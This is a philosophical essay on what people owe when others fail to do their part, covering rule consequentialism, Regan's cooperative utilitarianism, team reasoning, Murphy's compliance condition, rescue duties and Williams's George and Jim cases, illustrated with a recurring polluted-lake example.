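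This may sound too silly to matter, but the lake case contains a dud. Suppose four factories have irrevocably refused to filter, so the lake can't recover. If recovery would have been worth 18, universal filtering would have produced a total of 3, and "always treat water" would have been the better rule. If recovery would have been worth 30, "always filter" is better. Under the simplest rule consequentialism, the fifth factory should therefore find out how much recovery would have been worth before deciding whether to filter, even though filtering would now waste its money. That value would matter if the lake still had some chance of recovering, but it has none.

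Rule consequentialists might try to avoid this by also counting what happens when this particular actor follows the rule in its actual circumstances. Podgorski argues that if they rank rules by compliance, this takes them back to choosing the best response. Suppose a code is said to be best on average, or at every rate of compliance, but requires something other than the best act in the actor's exact circumstances. A second code could be identical except that it requires the best act in those circumstances. The second code does better there and equally well everywhere else, so the first code wasn't the best.

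The argument applies beyond rule consequentialism to the practical reading of Kant's test, where a landmine could determine whether a purpose would still succeed if everyone acted on the same maxim. But Podgorski exempts Rawls because he was judging institutions rather than individual acts. We can say it would be best if all five factories filtered, and criticise them for failing to, without concluding that one of them should filter alone.

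Some philosophers find that hard to accept. David Estlund imagines two doctors, Slice and Patch, who are both needed for an operation. Each goes to play golf, knowing that the other won't turn up. Something has clearly gone wrong, but Podgorski doubts that Slice acts wrongly by staying away. Cutting the patient open with nobody to close the wound would be useless at best. This seems right if Slice could do nothing about Patch, but Slice has much less of an excuse if a phone call would have brought them both to the hospital.

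### Replies

One reply is to rank rules only by their effects in normal worlds, which contain no such devices. Podgorski finds this ad hoc, because landmines only exaggerate something common. Universal pacifism, for example, would have very large benefits that one person can't get by being a pacifist alone. Another reply is that the best rules give us only one reason among others, so a real disaster can outweigh it. We would then not have to do the jumping jack, but a dud could still decide what we should do whenever the other reasons were nearly equal.

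Perl gives a more radical reply, which he calls the Patterned View. He drops imagined worlds altogether and credits each rule with the good and bad that actually result from the acts it classifies as right. He credits a rule that requires fair trials with the trust that real fair trials have created, and a rule that permits framing innocent people only with whatever good that has done. Perl also requires the rules to be general, so that a sheriff can't propose one under which he alone may frame people.

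*Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?* (Rumbold 2024) argues that it doesn't. The lake example suggests why. If factories at a hundred other lakes have all filtered and those lakes have recovered, the filter rule has an excellent record, and one more wasted filter will hardly affect it. A rule with a clause for cases where others don't filter might have a better record. But if following that rule had once caused a catastrophe at a distant lake, its record could be worse than the simple rule's, although nothing at this lake had changed. The events at other lakes are real, but the fifth factory has no more control over them than over an imagined world.

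In his later paper, Perl accepts the objection to theories, including Hooker's, Ridge's and Parfit's, that depend on merely possible patterns of behaviour. He defends only theories based on actual patterns. Critics test these with cases such as one where a gremlin causes a real disaster whenever somebody rejects a cruel moral code. Such a theory might then imply that the cruel code is true, which seems absurd. Perl replies that the critics beg the question by assuming that we can tell by reflection how moral truths would change if the facts did. Rule consequentialists already have reason to deny this, because most of us can't compare the effects of different rules as a development economist could.

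That may be a fair answer to gremlins, but it creates a problem for Hooker, whose main argument for rule consequentialism is that it fits our moral convictions better than its rivals do. If we can't trust our convictions about how duties change with circumstances, they help us less in deciding what to do when compliance drops.

Suikkanen's *Act and Rule Consequentialism* (2024) attempts a compromise by combining the two theories in its title. It uses the ideal code to help explain which character traits are virtues and why acting on them has value for the person who does so. Suikkanen wants to preserve the view that we should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, without requiring us to follow the ideal code when other people's failure to follow it has made doing so pointless.

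Podgorski does not deny that patterns of behaviour can matter. Someone who drives a getaway car is taking part in a robbery, and this counts against doing it even if the robbers would have found another driver. But the robbery is actually happening, unlike the joint clean-up of the lake. Perl notes that Donald Regan and, in his later work, Christopher Woodard take a middle position, in which the benefits of cooperation affect what someone ought to do only if she can help to bring them about. On this view, a factory has to find out which of its neighbours are willing to cooperate.

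## Cooperating with whoever is willing

A group can do badly even when none of its members could have done better alone. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, starts with two things utilitarians want from a moral theory. Anyone who follows it should produce the best results he can in his circumstances, which include what other people do, and if everyone follows it, they should produce the best results they can together. People who favour best responses have concentrated on the first, and rule consequentialists on the second. Regan argues that no theory of the kind either side has defended can guarantee both, and offers one that he thinks can.

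### Whiff and Poof

In Regan's main example, two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not. Neither can influence the other. The numbers give the value of the whole outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the total is 6. Neither can improve it alone, because if only one pushes, the total falls to 0. Each has done what is best given what the other did, but the total is 4 lower than it could have been. The five factories are stuck in the same way when they are all treating water.

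Regan thinks Whiff and Poof obviously should both push their buttons, but he denies that the principle of choosing the best response makes this obvious. If Poof leaves his button alone, for whatever reason, then under that principle Whiff must leave his alone too. J. L. Mackie had argued that two well-informed people of goodwill would reach the highest total. Regan points out that Mackie never mentions the principle in his argument, which was supposed to defend it.

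An appeal to symmetry fails as well. The argument is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so they should do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. But suppose the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. By the same argument, both should push, for a total of 3, even though the total would be 4 if only one did.

### The proof

Regan calls a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Satisfying a theory means doing what it requires, not just trying to.

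Regan calls a theory exclusively act-oriented if whether someone satisfies it depends only on which act he performs, not on his motives or how he decided. The theory that each person should choose the best response is of this type, as are the usual rule-based views. In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a review of the book, Sobel (1985) notes that Regan gives no exact general definition, which makes it hard to be sure that every earlier utilitarian theory is covered. But the proof only requires that, in the button case, the theory permits at least one of Whiff's two acts whatever Poof does, and that Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he performs an act it permits.

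Suppose such a theory were adaptable. Anyone who satisfied it would be doing the best he could given what the others did, because if he could have improved the result by acting differently, the group satisfying the theory would not have done its best. Now suppose Poof doesn't push. The best Whiff can do is not to push either, so the theory can't permit him to push. It has to permit something, so it permits not pushing, and Whiff satisfies it by not pushing. The same is true of Poof if Whiff doesn't push. So when neither pushes, both satisfy the theory and the total is 6. But they could have produced 10 by both pushing, so the theory isn't adaptable.

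The argument also applies to the lake, with filtering in place of pushing. It does not depend on anyone making a mistake. Whiff and Poof could each have an infallible and effortless way to find the best response, and if neither was going to push, both would correctly conclude that they should not.

An adaptable theory must therefore require something besides the act. Regan shows that a theory can do this in silly ways. Suppose a theory says that if Poof doesn't push, Whiff must refrain from pushing and also think of a number greater than any Poof is thinking of, and vice versa. They can't both think of the greater number, so they can both satisfy the theory only if they both push. This theory is adaptable in the button case, so adaptability can't be all we want from a theory.

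### Regan's procedure

Regan's own theory is that each person ought to cooperate, "with whoever else is co-operating", in producing the best results possible given how everyone else behaves. In outline, an actor should:

1. Be ready to do its part in the best plan for the willing group, whoever turns out to belong to it.
2. Find out who else is willing and understands the situation.
3. Predict what the rest will do, including how they would respond to attempts to influence them.
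4. Work out the best plan for the willing group in the light of that prediction.
5. Carry out its part of the plan.

Regan credits the basic idea to a neglected passage by the economist Roy Harrod. Harrod suggested that when a useful practice isn't generally followed, we should ask whether it would still do enough good if only conscientious people followed it.

An actor that finds no willing partners just chooses its best response to what the others do. If it takes two people to launch a lifeboat, for example, a lone volunteer can only stand ready. An actor that does find willing partners makes plans with them and takes only the behavior of the unwilling as given.

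If all five factories at the lake are willing to cooperate and identify each other as willing, the best plan is for all of them to filter. Suppose only three are willing and the other two will treat water. The total will be −7 if the three filter and 5 if they treat water. If the other two will do nothing, the total will be −9 if the three filter and 3 if they treat water. In both cases, the three should spend their money on treatment.

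Outsiders who are unwilling to cooperate may still be willing to filter. If the two outsiders are going to install filters because their insurer insists on it, the other three should filter too. The outsiders' responses to influence are also part of their behaviour, so before giving up on the lake, the three should see whether they can persuade the outsiders to filter or pay for their filters. If the three paid for all five filters, each would pay 5, and the total would still be 15. Whether anyone could be obliged to pay that much is a separate question.

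### Knowing who is willing

Whiff needs to know that Poof is willing. But Poof won't push if he thinks Whiff is selfish, so Whiff also needs to be right about what Poof believes about him. Then he needs to be right about what Poof thinks Whiff believes, and so on forever. Regan replies that they can cooperate without the whole series of beliefs. It is enough if each correctly believes that the other means well and understands the situation, and has no false beliefs further up the series.

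The factories could get most of this from a meeting, where each of the five directors would hear the others state their intentions and see that everyone else had heard them too. If they wrote to each other privately instead, each director may not know whether the others had received all of their letters.

The procedure also looks circular. A willing person is someone who will work with whoever else is willing, so whether Whiff belongs to the group seems to depend on whether Poof does, and vice versa. Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's version as either circular or self-contradictory. The apparent circularity is a danger for Regan's theory too. If Whiff and Poof could each follow the procedure correctly and still conclude that the other was not a partner, both would satisfy the theory while leaving their buttons alone, and the total would be 6 again.

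Regan therefore builds a far more detailed procedure, in which each person repeatedly strikes people off a provisional list of partners. He claims that it takes a finite number of steps and that the people who correctly complete it identify exactly one another. Whiff needs to know only that Poof will do whatever Poof concludes is his part. If Whiff had to predict that Poof would push, the original problem would return.

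This may remove the logical difficulty, but it doesn't tell Whiff how to find out about Poof before he has to decide. By "identify", Regan means only having a true belief about who the partners are, and he says it doesn't matter how anyone arrives at it. Sobel suggests that followers of the theory could form true but unfortunate beliefs about each other in the same ways as fortunate ones, such as by guessing correctly, or by telling each other what they intend and believing what they hear. If Regan's detailed procedure works as he claims, two people who end up with 6 can't both have completed it correctly, so their result doesn't count against the theory.

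### What it costs to find out

Identifying partners takes time and money. Regan deliberately leaves this out of his definition of adaptability, which counts the results of people's acts but not the other effects of going through the procedure. He thinks this omission only slightly weakens his case.

A commenter on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a post on the blog *Philosophy, etc.*, imagines a button that works only for a moment. Anyone who stops to identify partners will miss it, while someone who just chooses might push it in time. The blogger replies that Regan's followers would not be choosing a worse option over a better one, since their way of thinking would have made the better one unavailable. This is a fair defence of the theory's logic, but it doesn't help anyone who needed the button pushed.

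Decisions about the lake are slower, and we can work out how much the factories should be prepared to spend on finding out who is willing. Five filters are worth 10 more than five lots of treatment. If there is a 20% chance that all five factories are willing, and they would otherwise all treat water, a reliable way of finding out is worth up to 2 (20% of 10) to them altogether. If it costs more than that, they should treat water without asking. Harrod thought a rough idea of who is willing would do in practice, and Regan agrees.

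### May a theory require a motive?

Regan gets around his own proof by requiring certain attitudes and beliefs as well as acts. Suppose Poof is selfish and pushes only because he wrongly believes it will benefit him. Whiff realises this and pushes too. The total is 10, but Regan denies that they have cooperated, and Poof hasn't satisfied Regan's theory.

This is an odd thing for a utilitarian to hold, because if all five filters are running, it makes no difference to the lake that one factory installed its filter for publicity. But the motive affects what would happen if things changed. A factory that wants publicity may stop when the reporters leave, while a willing factory will keep going as long as the plan makes sense, and will switch to treating water if a neighbour's filter fails for good.

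A commenter on a later posting of *Co-operative Utilitarianism* argues that when choosing a theory to follow, we shouldn't judge it by people who merely happen to do what it recommends, because other people respond to how they expect us to decide. This is a good practical reason to care how an actor decides, but it is weaker than Regan's requirement because it depends on others being able to tell how the actor decides. If a mind-reader were going to poison the lake unless the directors stopped thinking about cooperation, a utilitarian should want them to stop.

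We could instead leave motives out and assign duties to groups. Sobel mentions a theory of Earl Conee's that does this, and the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar proposal in a comment on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*. On Ord's view, Whiff and Poof together ought to push, even though neither ought to push if the other won't. This neatly describes what went wrong. But as the blogger replied, only individuals make decisions, so it is unclear what Whiff should do about a duty that belongs to the pair.

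Sobel also thinks that, for each person considered individually, Regan's theory and the principle of choosing the best response always permit the same acts. If so, an actor that already knows what everyone else will do learns nothing from Regan about what to do. Regan's procedure is useful earlier, when the others are still deciding and they and the actor are trying to predict each other.

### "What should we do?"

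Game theorists call the same puzzle Hi-Lo. Two players each choose 1 or 2. The outcome is worth 20 if both choose 1, 10 if both choose 2, and nothing if they choose differently. As with the buttons, the principle of choosing the best response doesn't explain why both should choose 1.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, among others, developed team reasoning as a solution. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other player will do?" She looks for the best combination of choices and does her part in it. Team reasoning is like Regan's procedure without the search for partners, so it works well when the players can take for granted who is on the team.

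When willing actors can't confer, asking what "we" should do may favour the less ambitious plan. Suppose that each of the five factories has an independent 80% chance of being willing, that the unwilling ones will treat water, and that the willing ones can't confer. The expected total is about −1.2 if the policy is for willing factories to filter, and 5 if it is for them to treat water. The filter policy is better only if each factory is more than about 90% likely to be willing.

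Yet if the filter policy is already in place, a willing factory that considers only its own choice should filter, because this raises the expected total by 8.3. It takes its neighbours' spending as given and looks only at the chance that its own filter will complete the set. A team would also count the money all the willing factories could save by switching to treatment together. So willing actors who each choose a best response can get stuck with a plan that is too ambitious as well as one that is too modest.

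### The altruist's dilemma

*Doing our ‘best’?* (Hayward, 2024) applies these ideas to Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as he can. Henry asks for advice from an imaginary organisation modelled on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others. The organisation tells him that political reform would be enormously valuable, but that it needs many people and probably won't get them. It advises him to take a well-paid job and give money to effective charities. Then Henry realises that many of his talented friends have received the same advice, and that reform is unlikely largely because people like them have decided it is.

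Henry could assume that each of the others is equally likely to choose either option. This works in Hi-Lo, because choosing 1 then has an expected value of 10 and choosing 2 has an expected value of 5. But reform needs a lot of people, and if each is only 50% likely to join, Hayward thinks Henry should expect too few. In the lake case, a filter is also a worse choice than treatment if each other factory is 50% likely to install one, so five public-spirited factories that know nothing about one another would all treat water.

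Hayward thinks the organisation could not solve this by telling everyone to go into politics. Henry and his friends follow advice only if they can see that it is rational, and if each has most reason to give to charity, being told otherwise won't change that. He allows that advice can settle a tie between two equally good plans by making one stand out, but Henry isn't facing a tie.

This conclusion seems hasty. If Henry's friends all hear the recommendation, and each knows that the others have heard it, each has some reason to expect the others to follow it. They don't have to be certain, just as a factory can reasonably filter without being certain that its neighbours will. A recommendation from an adviser they all respect might give them enough confidence.

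Hayward has a stronger argument about team reasoning itself. It would be best for Henry to reason as a team member only if enough of his friends do too. If they all wait for the others, nobody starts. If Henry uses team reasoning to decide whether to use team reasoning, he will go into politics even if he ends up there alone. Hayward concludes that Henry has one kind of moral reason to do his part in the best thing he and his friends could do together, and another to do whatever is best given what he can predict about them, and that neither kind is more basic.

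Hayward also says that when many people are trying to do what is best, there is often no single fact about which option is best. This is harder to accept, because either enough of Henry's friends will go into politics or they won't, even if Henry doesn't know which. But Hayward is right that their willingness is not simply there for Henry to discover, although Regan's procedure can make it sound that way. It depends partly on what they expect of him.

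Hayward wants to remove the conflict by changing people's expectations. If a community makes cooperation the default, through a habit of solidarity like that of the trade unions and through laws that punish defectors, each member can count on the rest, and both kinds of reason favour joining in. Henry can work towards such a community, but he can't create it by himself, and he has to choose a career in the meantime.

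### Promises with conditions

A conditional commitment can reassure willing actors before the whole community changes. In the obvious version, each factory promises to filter its water if the other four do. All five can keep that promise by filtering, as they could with a rule of the same form, but as Hayward puts it, strictly conditional cooperators lack a trigger.

Making cooperation conditional on signatures works better. Suppose the factories draw up a contract that binds nobody until all five have signed. If one refuses, the other four can treat water as they would have anyway. If all five sign, the lake recovers. A willing factory loses nothing by signing, even if it doubts the others will, whereas installing a filter at once would be a mistake unless it were fairly confident in them. Similarly, treaties often take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them.

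Signing a contract to install filters doesn't guarantee that the factories will install them. Regan notes that if Whiff and Poof agree to push and then both break the agreement, each has still done what was best given what the other did. People often keep an agreement only because they expect others to keep it, so an agreement may depend on the confidence it is meant to create. A fine for breaking the contract can help by influencing factories that care about their own money, which gives everyone else more reason to rely on them. It wouldn't influence a perfectly public-spirited factory, which wouldn't care whether the money was in its own account or its neighbour's.

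How much the factories can rely on bare promises depends on what each could gain by lying. A public-spirited factory that intends to treat water has no reason to say that it will filter, since that would only lead its neighbours to waste their money. A fisherman who intends to overfish gains if the others hold back, so they have much less reason to trust his promise to do the same. In experiments, many people contribute more when others do, but someone who won't has good reason to claim that he will.

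If the factories can't trust each other's promises, they may be able to check each other's conduct. Each could pay 3 to a trustee who buys all five filters once the full 15 has arrived and otherwise returns the money. No factory would then have to spend money based on a prediction about whether the others would buy filters. But the trustee can't make them run the filters at night. If nobody can inspect the outflows, the only evidence is the state of the lake, which comes too late and doesn't show who cheated.

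Poor inspection also weakens the promise. A factory that wants to stop filtering can say it believes a neighbour has already stopped, and nobody can prove it is lying. A firm that ties its restraint to what its competitors do has the same excuse if their conduct is secret. To make such a promise credible, the firm would have to say in advance what evidence would release it from the promise and let someone else decide whether that evidence exists.

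## Limits on what other people's failures can demand

Willing actors can agree on the best plan open to them and still have too much to do, because some of the people who should have shared the work have refused. Supporters of the fourth answer think that other people's wrongdoing should not determine what an actor has to bear or do. They may mean that people who have already done their share should not have to take on the burden when others default. Or they may mean that an actor can refuse to do something bad even if somebody else will then do something worse. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

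### Murphy's compliance condition

Utilitarians hold that we should do as much good as we can, and people often object that this is too demanding. Someone in a rich country might have to keep giving money away until giving more would hurt her as much as it helped anyone else. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thinks this objection amounts to little more than a defence of the status quo. He objects instead that utilitarianism is unfair to people who comply with it when others do not. If most rich people give nothing, the few who give have to give more to make up for them.

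Murphy had already proposed a remedy in *The demands of beneficence* (1993). His compliance condition is that a principle of beneficence, which requires us to benefit others, should not demand more of an agent as she expects fewer others to comply. Let D(c) be the sacrifice that the principle demands of an agent who expects a proportion c of the others to comply. D(c) must not rise as c falls, so it can never exceed D(1), the sacrifice that the agent would have to make under full compliance. Murphy's own principle is that each person should do as much good as she can without having to sacrifice more than D(1).

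In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain why Murphy applies the condition to helping people but not to harming them. Each of us has a duty not to harm others, whatever everyone else does. But Murphy thinks the duty to help belongs collectively to everyone who can help, and that each of them owes only a fair share of it.

The condition limits how much an agent has to sacrifice, but doesn't require her to act as if everyone else were complying. A commenter on *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), another post on *Philosophy, etc.*, objected that it would be absurd to give a patient one dose of a medicine that only works in two doses, just because one dose was your share. The blogger replied that Murphy's view only fixes the size of the sacrifice, which you can make in another way. So if a factory's neighbours won't filter, Murphy's view can require it to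 spend its 3 on treating water instead.

The limit matters when the willing could finish the job by paying more. In the earlier example, the fifth factory refuses to buy a filter but will let the other four fit one, which would cost them 3.75 each instead of 3. If we measure sacrifice by what each factory pays, Murphy's condition implies that the four don't have to pay the extra 0.75. If they treat water instead and the fifth does nothing, the total is 4 rather than 15, so everyone together loses 11 while the four save 3 between them.

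### Ten children and five bystanders

Suppose ten children are drowning in a pond and five equally strong swimmers are standing on the bank. If all five help, each has to save two. But two walk away, and after the other three have saved two children each, four are still in the water and will drown if the swimmers stop. Each swimmer could make a third rescue, which would be exhausting but safe, and that would leave one child. To save the last child, one of them would have to make a fourth rescue, which would be dangerous.

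Peter Singer, who made the drowning child a standard example in moral philosophy, thinks that we have to do more when others do less. According to Finley's *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023), he answers the complaint that this is unfair by saying that it is unfortunate that other people aren't giving, but someone who gives more than her share will still prevent more suffering. Kugelberg and Stemplowska compare bystanders who leave with bystanders who can't reach the water because a fallen tree blocks their way. In either case, it seems that whoever can still reach the children ought to save them. Non-utilitarians can agree, as long as they limit how much a rescuer must sacrifice. The three swimmers would then have to go in a third time, but perhaps not a fourth.

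Murphy's condition, applied strictly, implies that they may stop at two. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, discusses a simpler case with two children and two adults, Jane and John, in which John refuses to help. According to Horton, Murphy accepts that Jane does not have to save the second child, even if it would take only a small sacrifice. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe Murphy as more flexible, allowing that some special emergencies may be exceptions, but not repeated ones. Such an exception is hard to keep small, because world poverty, the usual example of a burden that most people decline to share, is an emergency for every child who is dying of it.

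Kugelberg and Stemplowska also ask when fair shares should be calculated. If two swimmers leave a minute before the third arrives, are there five potential rescuers or three? If there are three, their fair share was never two children each. We could avoid the problem by dividing the remaining rescues again whenever somebody leaves, but then the three swimmers would have to do the other two's share as well.

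They add that shares already depend on what others do. If one swimmer easily saves all ten children, the other four no longer have a duty to save anyone. This second objection seems weaker, because Murphy's condition sets only an upper limit on duties and so allows them to shrink. But he still has to explain why other people's generosity can reduce our duties when their failures can't increase them.

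L. Jonathan Cohen defended a similar view in 1981 with an argument about responsibility. According to lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he imagined a ship's engineer who leaves the steering to a helmsman. If the helmsman lets the ship go off course, it doesn't follow that the engineer did. Similarly, a rescuer who leaves two children to her partner hasn't let them die if he fails to save them. This is convincing as long as she can expect him to do his job. If she sees him walk away, she is no longer leaving the children to anybody, just as an engineer who finds the helmsman asleep can't go back to the engine room. Fukuma (2022), in *Should We Take Up the Slack?*, reports that Cohen thought taking up the slack was good but beyond the call of duty. But according to the Pomona notes, he made an exception for a case with two children, where the remaining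 adult can't really refuse.

### Two kinds of duty

David Miller takes a position in between. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, he argues that when several people could carry out a rescue, they have a collective duty of justice, which they must divide fairly. Each then has a duty of justice to do her share. The victims have a right to that help, and a third party may use reasonable force to make her give it. If others default, she may also have a humanitarian duty to do more. But in general nobody may force her to do so, and she doesn't wrong the victims by refusing. In the pond case, the swimmers who left would have wronged the last four children, but the three who stayed would not.

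Miller gives the example of Ben and Charles, who borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it. Each should pay for half the repair. If Ben refuses, Charles may have a reason to pay for all of it, since Mary was generous, but he doesn't owe her Ben's half. Miller also imagines a lifeguard who won't interrupt his lunch to save a swimmer. If a passer-by saves the swimmer instead, she can demand compensation from the lifeguard. If she had been strong enough, she could rightly have forced him to do the rescue, but he had no such right over her.

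The lifeguard example shows convincingly that the lifeguard and the passer-by are not in the same position. It is less clear that the swimmer has no right to the passer-by's help once the lifeguard has refused. Miller accepts that if the passer-by had been alone on the beach, she would have owed the swimmer a rescue as a matter of justice. So the swimmer can lose a claim against her because the lifeguard refuses to act. Miller replies that principles of justice specify how to act on the assumption that others will follow them too, and that we need further principles for when they don't. But the swimmer needs the passer-by's help because the lifeguard has not done his part.

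Miller and his critics would often give the swimmers at the pond the same advice. They disagree more about whether people may be forced to do more than their fair share. Fukuma notes that Zofia Stemplowska, with refugees in mind, defends an enforceable duty to take up the slack when the burden is reasonable. If she is right, a state that had already taken in its fair share of refugees could not object in principle to pressure to make up for neighbours who refused, as long as the extra burden was reasonable. Miller's view would generally allow that objection.

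### Fairness to whom?

Murphy himself hesitates to call utilitarianism unfair in the usual sense, because when some people don't do their part, it makes the same demand of everyone, including them. Horton thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month's extra work and then demands a second month. The warden can't defend himself by saying that he does this to all the prisoners.

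But Horton argues that if the objection is about fairness, its strength should depend on what is at stake. It is very weak if Jane only has to get her clothes wet again to save a second child, and it could be decisive if the extra sacrifice is large. At the pond, this supports going in a third time and perhaps refusing to go in a fourth.

This is much better than an absolute limit, but it still has an awkward implication. Suppose a fourth rescue is just about worth the risk when a fallen tree has kept the others away. On Horton's view, a swimmer might have to attempt it then, but not if the others had simply walked off. That would be hard to explain to the tenth child, who has even more reason to complain if the others walked off. The blogger at *Philosophy, etc.* argues similarly that if it is unfair for us to have to do more because others won't help, it is much more unfair for the victims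 to suffer for the same reason.

Stephanie Collins's *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* discusses another complaint, that defaulters should not have the power to increase what morality demands of everybody else. She replies that we can't reject every duty that arises from somebody's wrongdoing, because we would then have no duty to help people whom others had oppressed or exploited. Another comment on the *Philosophy, etc.* post is about what Germans were obliged to risk to prevent the Holocaust. If everyone had complied with morality, Hitler would have given up his plans and nobody else would have had to sacrifice anything. Murphy's condition seems to imply that Germans had no duty to sacrifice anything in the real world either, which can't be right.

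### Separating the rescue from the bill

Finley agrees with critics that taking up the slack is unfair, but he blames the people who default, whom he calls burden dumpers, and not the principle that requires others to step in. In his view, a bystander who walks away wrongs both the children he had a duty to save and the other swimmers, who are left with more than their share. So the three who remain have to do at least some of the extra work, and they then have a complaint against the two who left. Finley suggests that the unfairness should count when we decide what compensation defaulters might owe, not as a reason against the rescue.

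At the lake, the four factories would pay 3.75 each, and the fifth would then owe them 3, which is what its filter would have cost. The lake recovers, and if the fifth factory pays, nobody has borne more than a fair share. This seems the best way to respect both the victims and the people who help them. Its weakness is that somebody has to make the defaulter pay. States and rival firms often can't make each other pay, and even a court can't undo a swimmer's exhaustion or the risk she took. When the four factories decide whether the extra cost is reasonable, they should therefore assume that they may never be repaid.

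The claim is also harder to state when several people fail to do their part. Finley imagines six drowning children and three adults, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three, while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones could say that if she had helped and Smith had not, the first adult would still have had to save three, so she has added nothing to his burden. Smith could say the same. Finley answers that each is at fault if she had a fair chance to respond to the reasons for helping and her failure, together with similar failures by others, was enough to leave the first adult with more than his share.

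In 2013, a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 people died. Italy began a large naval rescue operation and later asked the rest of the European Union to help pay for it. Finley thinks Italy had a complaint against every country that was not doing its share of rescues. But a country may choose which rescues to support, so France could have answered the complaint by helping Bulgaria with its land border, even if that did not reduce Italy's costs. Finley accepts this odd result because he thinks France's duty to Italy is to do its part of the whole job.

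Cohen worried that a duty to take up the slack would tempt people to default, since they would know that someone more conscientious would step in. Finley replies that expecting people to do something can mean predicting that they will do it or requiring them to. Even if we predict that others will save the children, we can still require the defaulter to do his part, so he has not escaped his duty. Finley admits that this doesn't settle whether people would be tempted.

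### Whether bystanders have shares at all

This debate rests on the assumption that each of the five swimmers had a share of two children. Collins thinks it makes sense to talk about shares of a group's duty only if the group is itself an agent. An airline is an agent because it has its own procedure for making decisions, distinct from how its members decide. "Polluters" and "the affluent" are not agents, and neither are five strangers on a bank. Only agents can act, so only agents can have duties to act. If the strangers have no joint duty to save ten children, there is nothing to divide between them, and Collins calls it a category error to speak of taking up someone else's slack. Each swimmer only has to ask how many children she can save before the sacrifice exceeds what can be morally required of her.

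Things are different inside a group agent, such as an airline. In 1979, an Air New Zealand plane crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. An inquiry blamed the airline's administrative procedures more than the individuals who had made the mistake. Collins thinks that the roles of the airline's members largely determine each member's share of its duty to the victims' families. We can then sensibly ask whether one employee should bear another's costs. Collins thinks employees don't have to make themselves destitute, but it would not be unfair to ask them to forgo a pay rise.

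If Collins is right, Murphy's limit has no basis in the cases that interest him most, since the world's rich people are not an agent. But Finley's complaint against the people who walk away would also be in doubt, because it depends on the claim that they left the others more than a fair share. Miller points out that Collins has elsewhere accepted that bystanders have a duty to organise themselves into a group that can act. He finds it hard to see why they would have that duty unless they already had a duty to carry out the rescue.

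Collins seems to draw the line in the wrong place. Ben and Charles do not together form an agent, but each plainly owes half the cost of the repair because of what they promised Mary. The same would be true of five factories that had signed a contract without setting up a joint body. Her argument is stronger when people have neither promised anything nor divided up the work, and in those cases we should be suspicious of anyone who is sure that their share is exactly two children.

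Promises also matter in Collins's own account of when people should help repair harm they did not wrongfully cause. If two people commit to each other to pursue some permissible end, and one of them reasonably pursues it but causes harm, she thinks the other has a duty to help put it right. She compares this to insurance. Suppose the five factories have committed to each other to clean up the lake, and one carefully installs a filter that leaks a chemical. On her proposal, the other four should help with the damage, but they would have no such duty if the factory had installed the filter carelessly.

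### George and Jim

So far, the extra action an actor might have to take has been good in itself but burdensome. Some people instead ask an actor to do something bad because the alternative is worse. Bernard Williams gives two cases of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which Smart argues for the theory and Williams argues against it.

George is a chemist in poor health who can't find a job. His wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. But if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will push the research forward with more enthusiasm than George would.

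Jim, a botanist, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The prisoners and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging Jim to accept.

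Utilitarians should say that George ought to take the job and that Jim ought to shoot, and Williams thinks they would find both answers obvious. He traces these answers to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. If all that matters is which states of affairs come about, I must be just as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I do myself, even when the outcome depends on somebody else's decision.

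Williams objects to seeing Pedro as the means by which Jim's refusal has its effects. Pedro has intentions of his own, and Jim's refusal only gives him the opportunity to carry them out. If the captain told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. Williams does not deny that Jim could prevent the deaths, or claim that they are none of Jim's business.

George's colleague argues much like the firm that wanted to join a harmful trade. We could doubt his predictions, since someone who refuses might not be replaced, but Williams gives George a reason to refuse even if they are true. People build their lives around certain commitments, as George has around his opposition to these weapons. Williams thinks it is absurd to ask George to set his commitment aside whenever other people's plans change which choice would have the best results. That demand would separate him from the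 convictions he acts on, and so would be an attack on his integrity.

Williams argues that utilitarians can't justify George's refusal by counting how miserable he would be in the laboratory. If taking the job is best before we count George's guilt, then by utilitarian standards the guilt is irrational. If utilitarians count distress that rests on views they consider irrational, they must also count the discomfort a prejudiced majority feels at the mere presence of a harmless minority. With enough prejudice, that could justify removing the minority. So utilitarians should give George's guilt no weight, and by their standards he still has to take the job.

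Williams has shown that George's objection to the work is more than a personal burden. But integrity alone can't settle what he should do. The enthusiastic chemist may be just as committed to his research, and that wouldn't make the research right. George's commitment counts because he has good reasons to oppose the weapons, so we still need to compare those reasons with the harm his refusal would allow. The argument is also harder to apply to a company because, although its staff may have built their lives around its mission, the company has no life of its own. A company would do better to rely on the distinction between what it does and what others do.

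### Working with wrongdoers

Christopher Kutz offers a different reason for caring about what we join. Under his Complicity Principle, which Collins quotes from Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000), I am accountable for the wrong that others do if I intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". If George takes the job, he will share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons, even if it makes fewer of them because of him.

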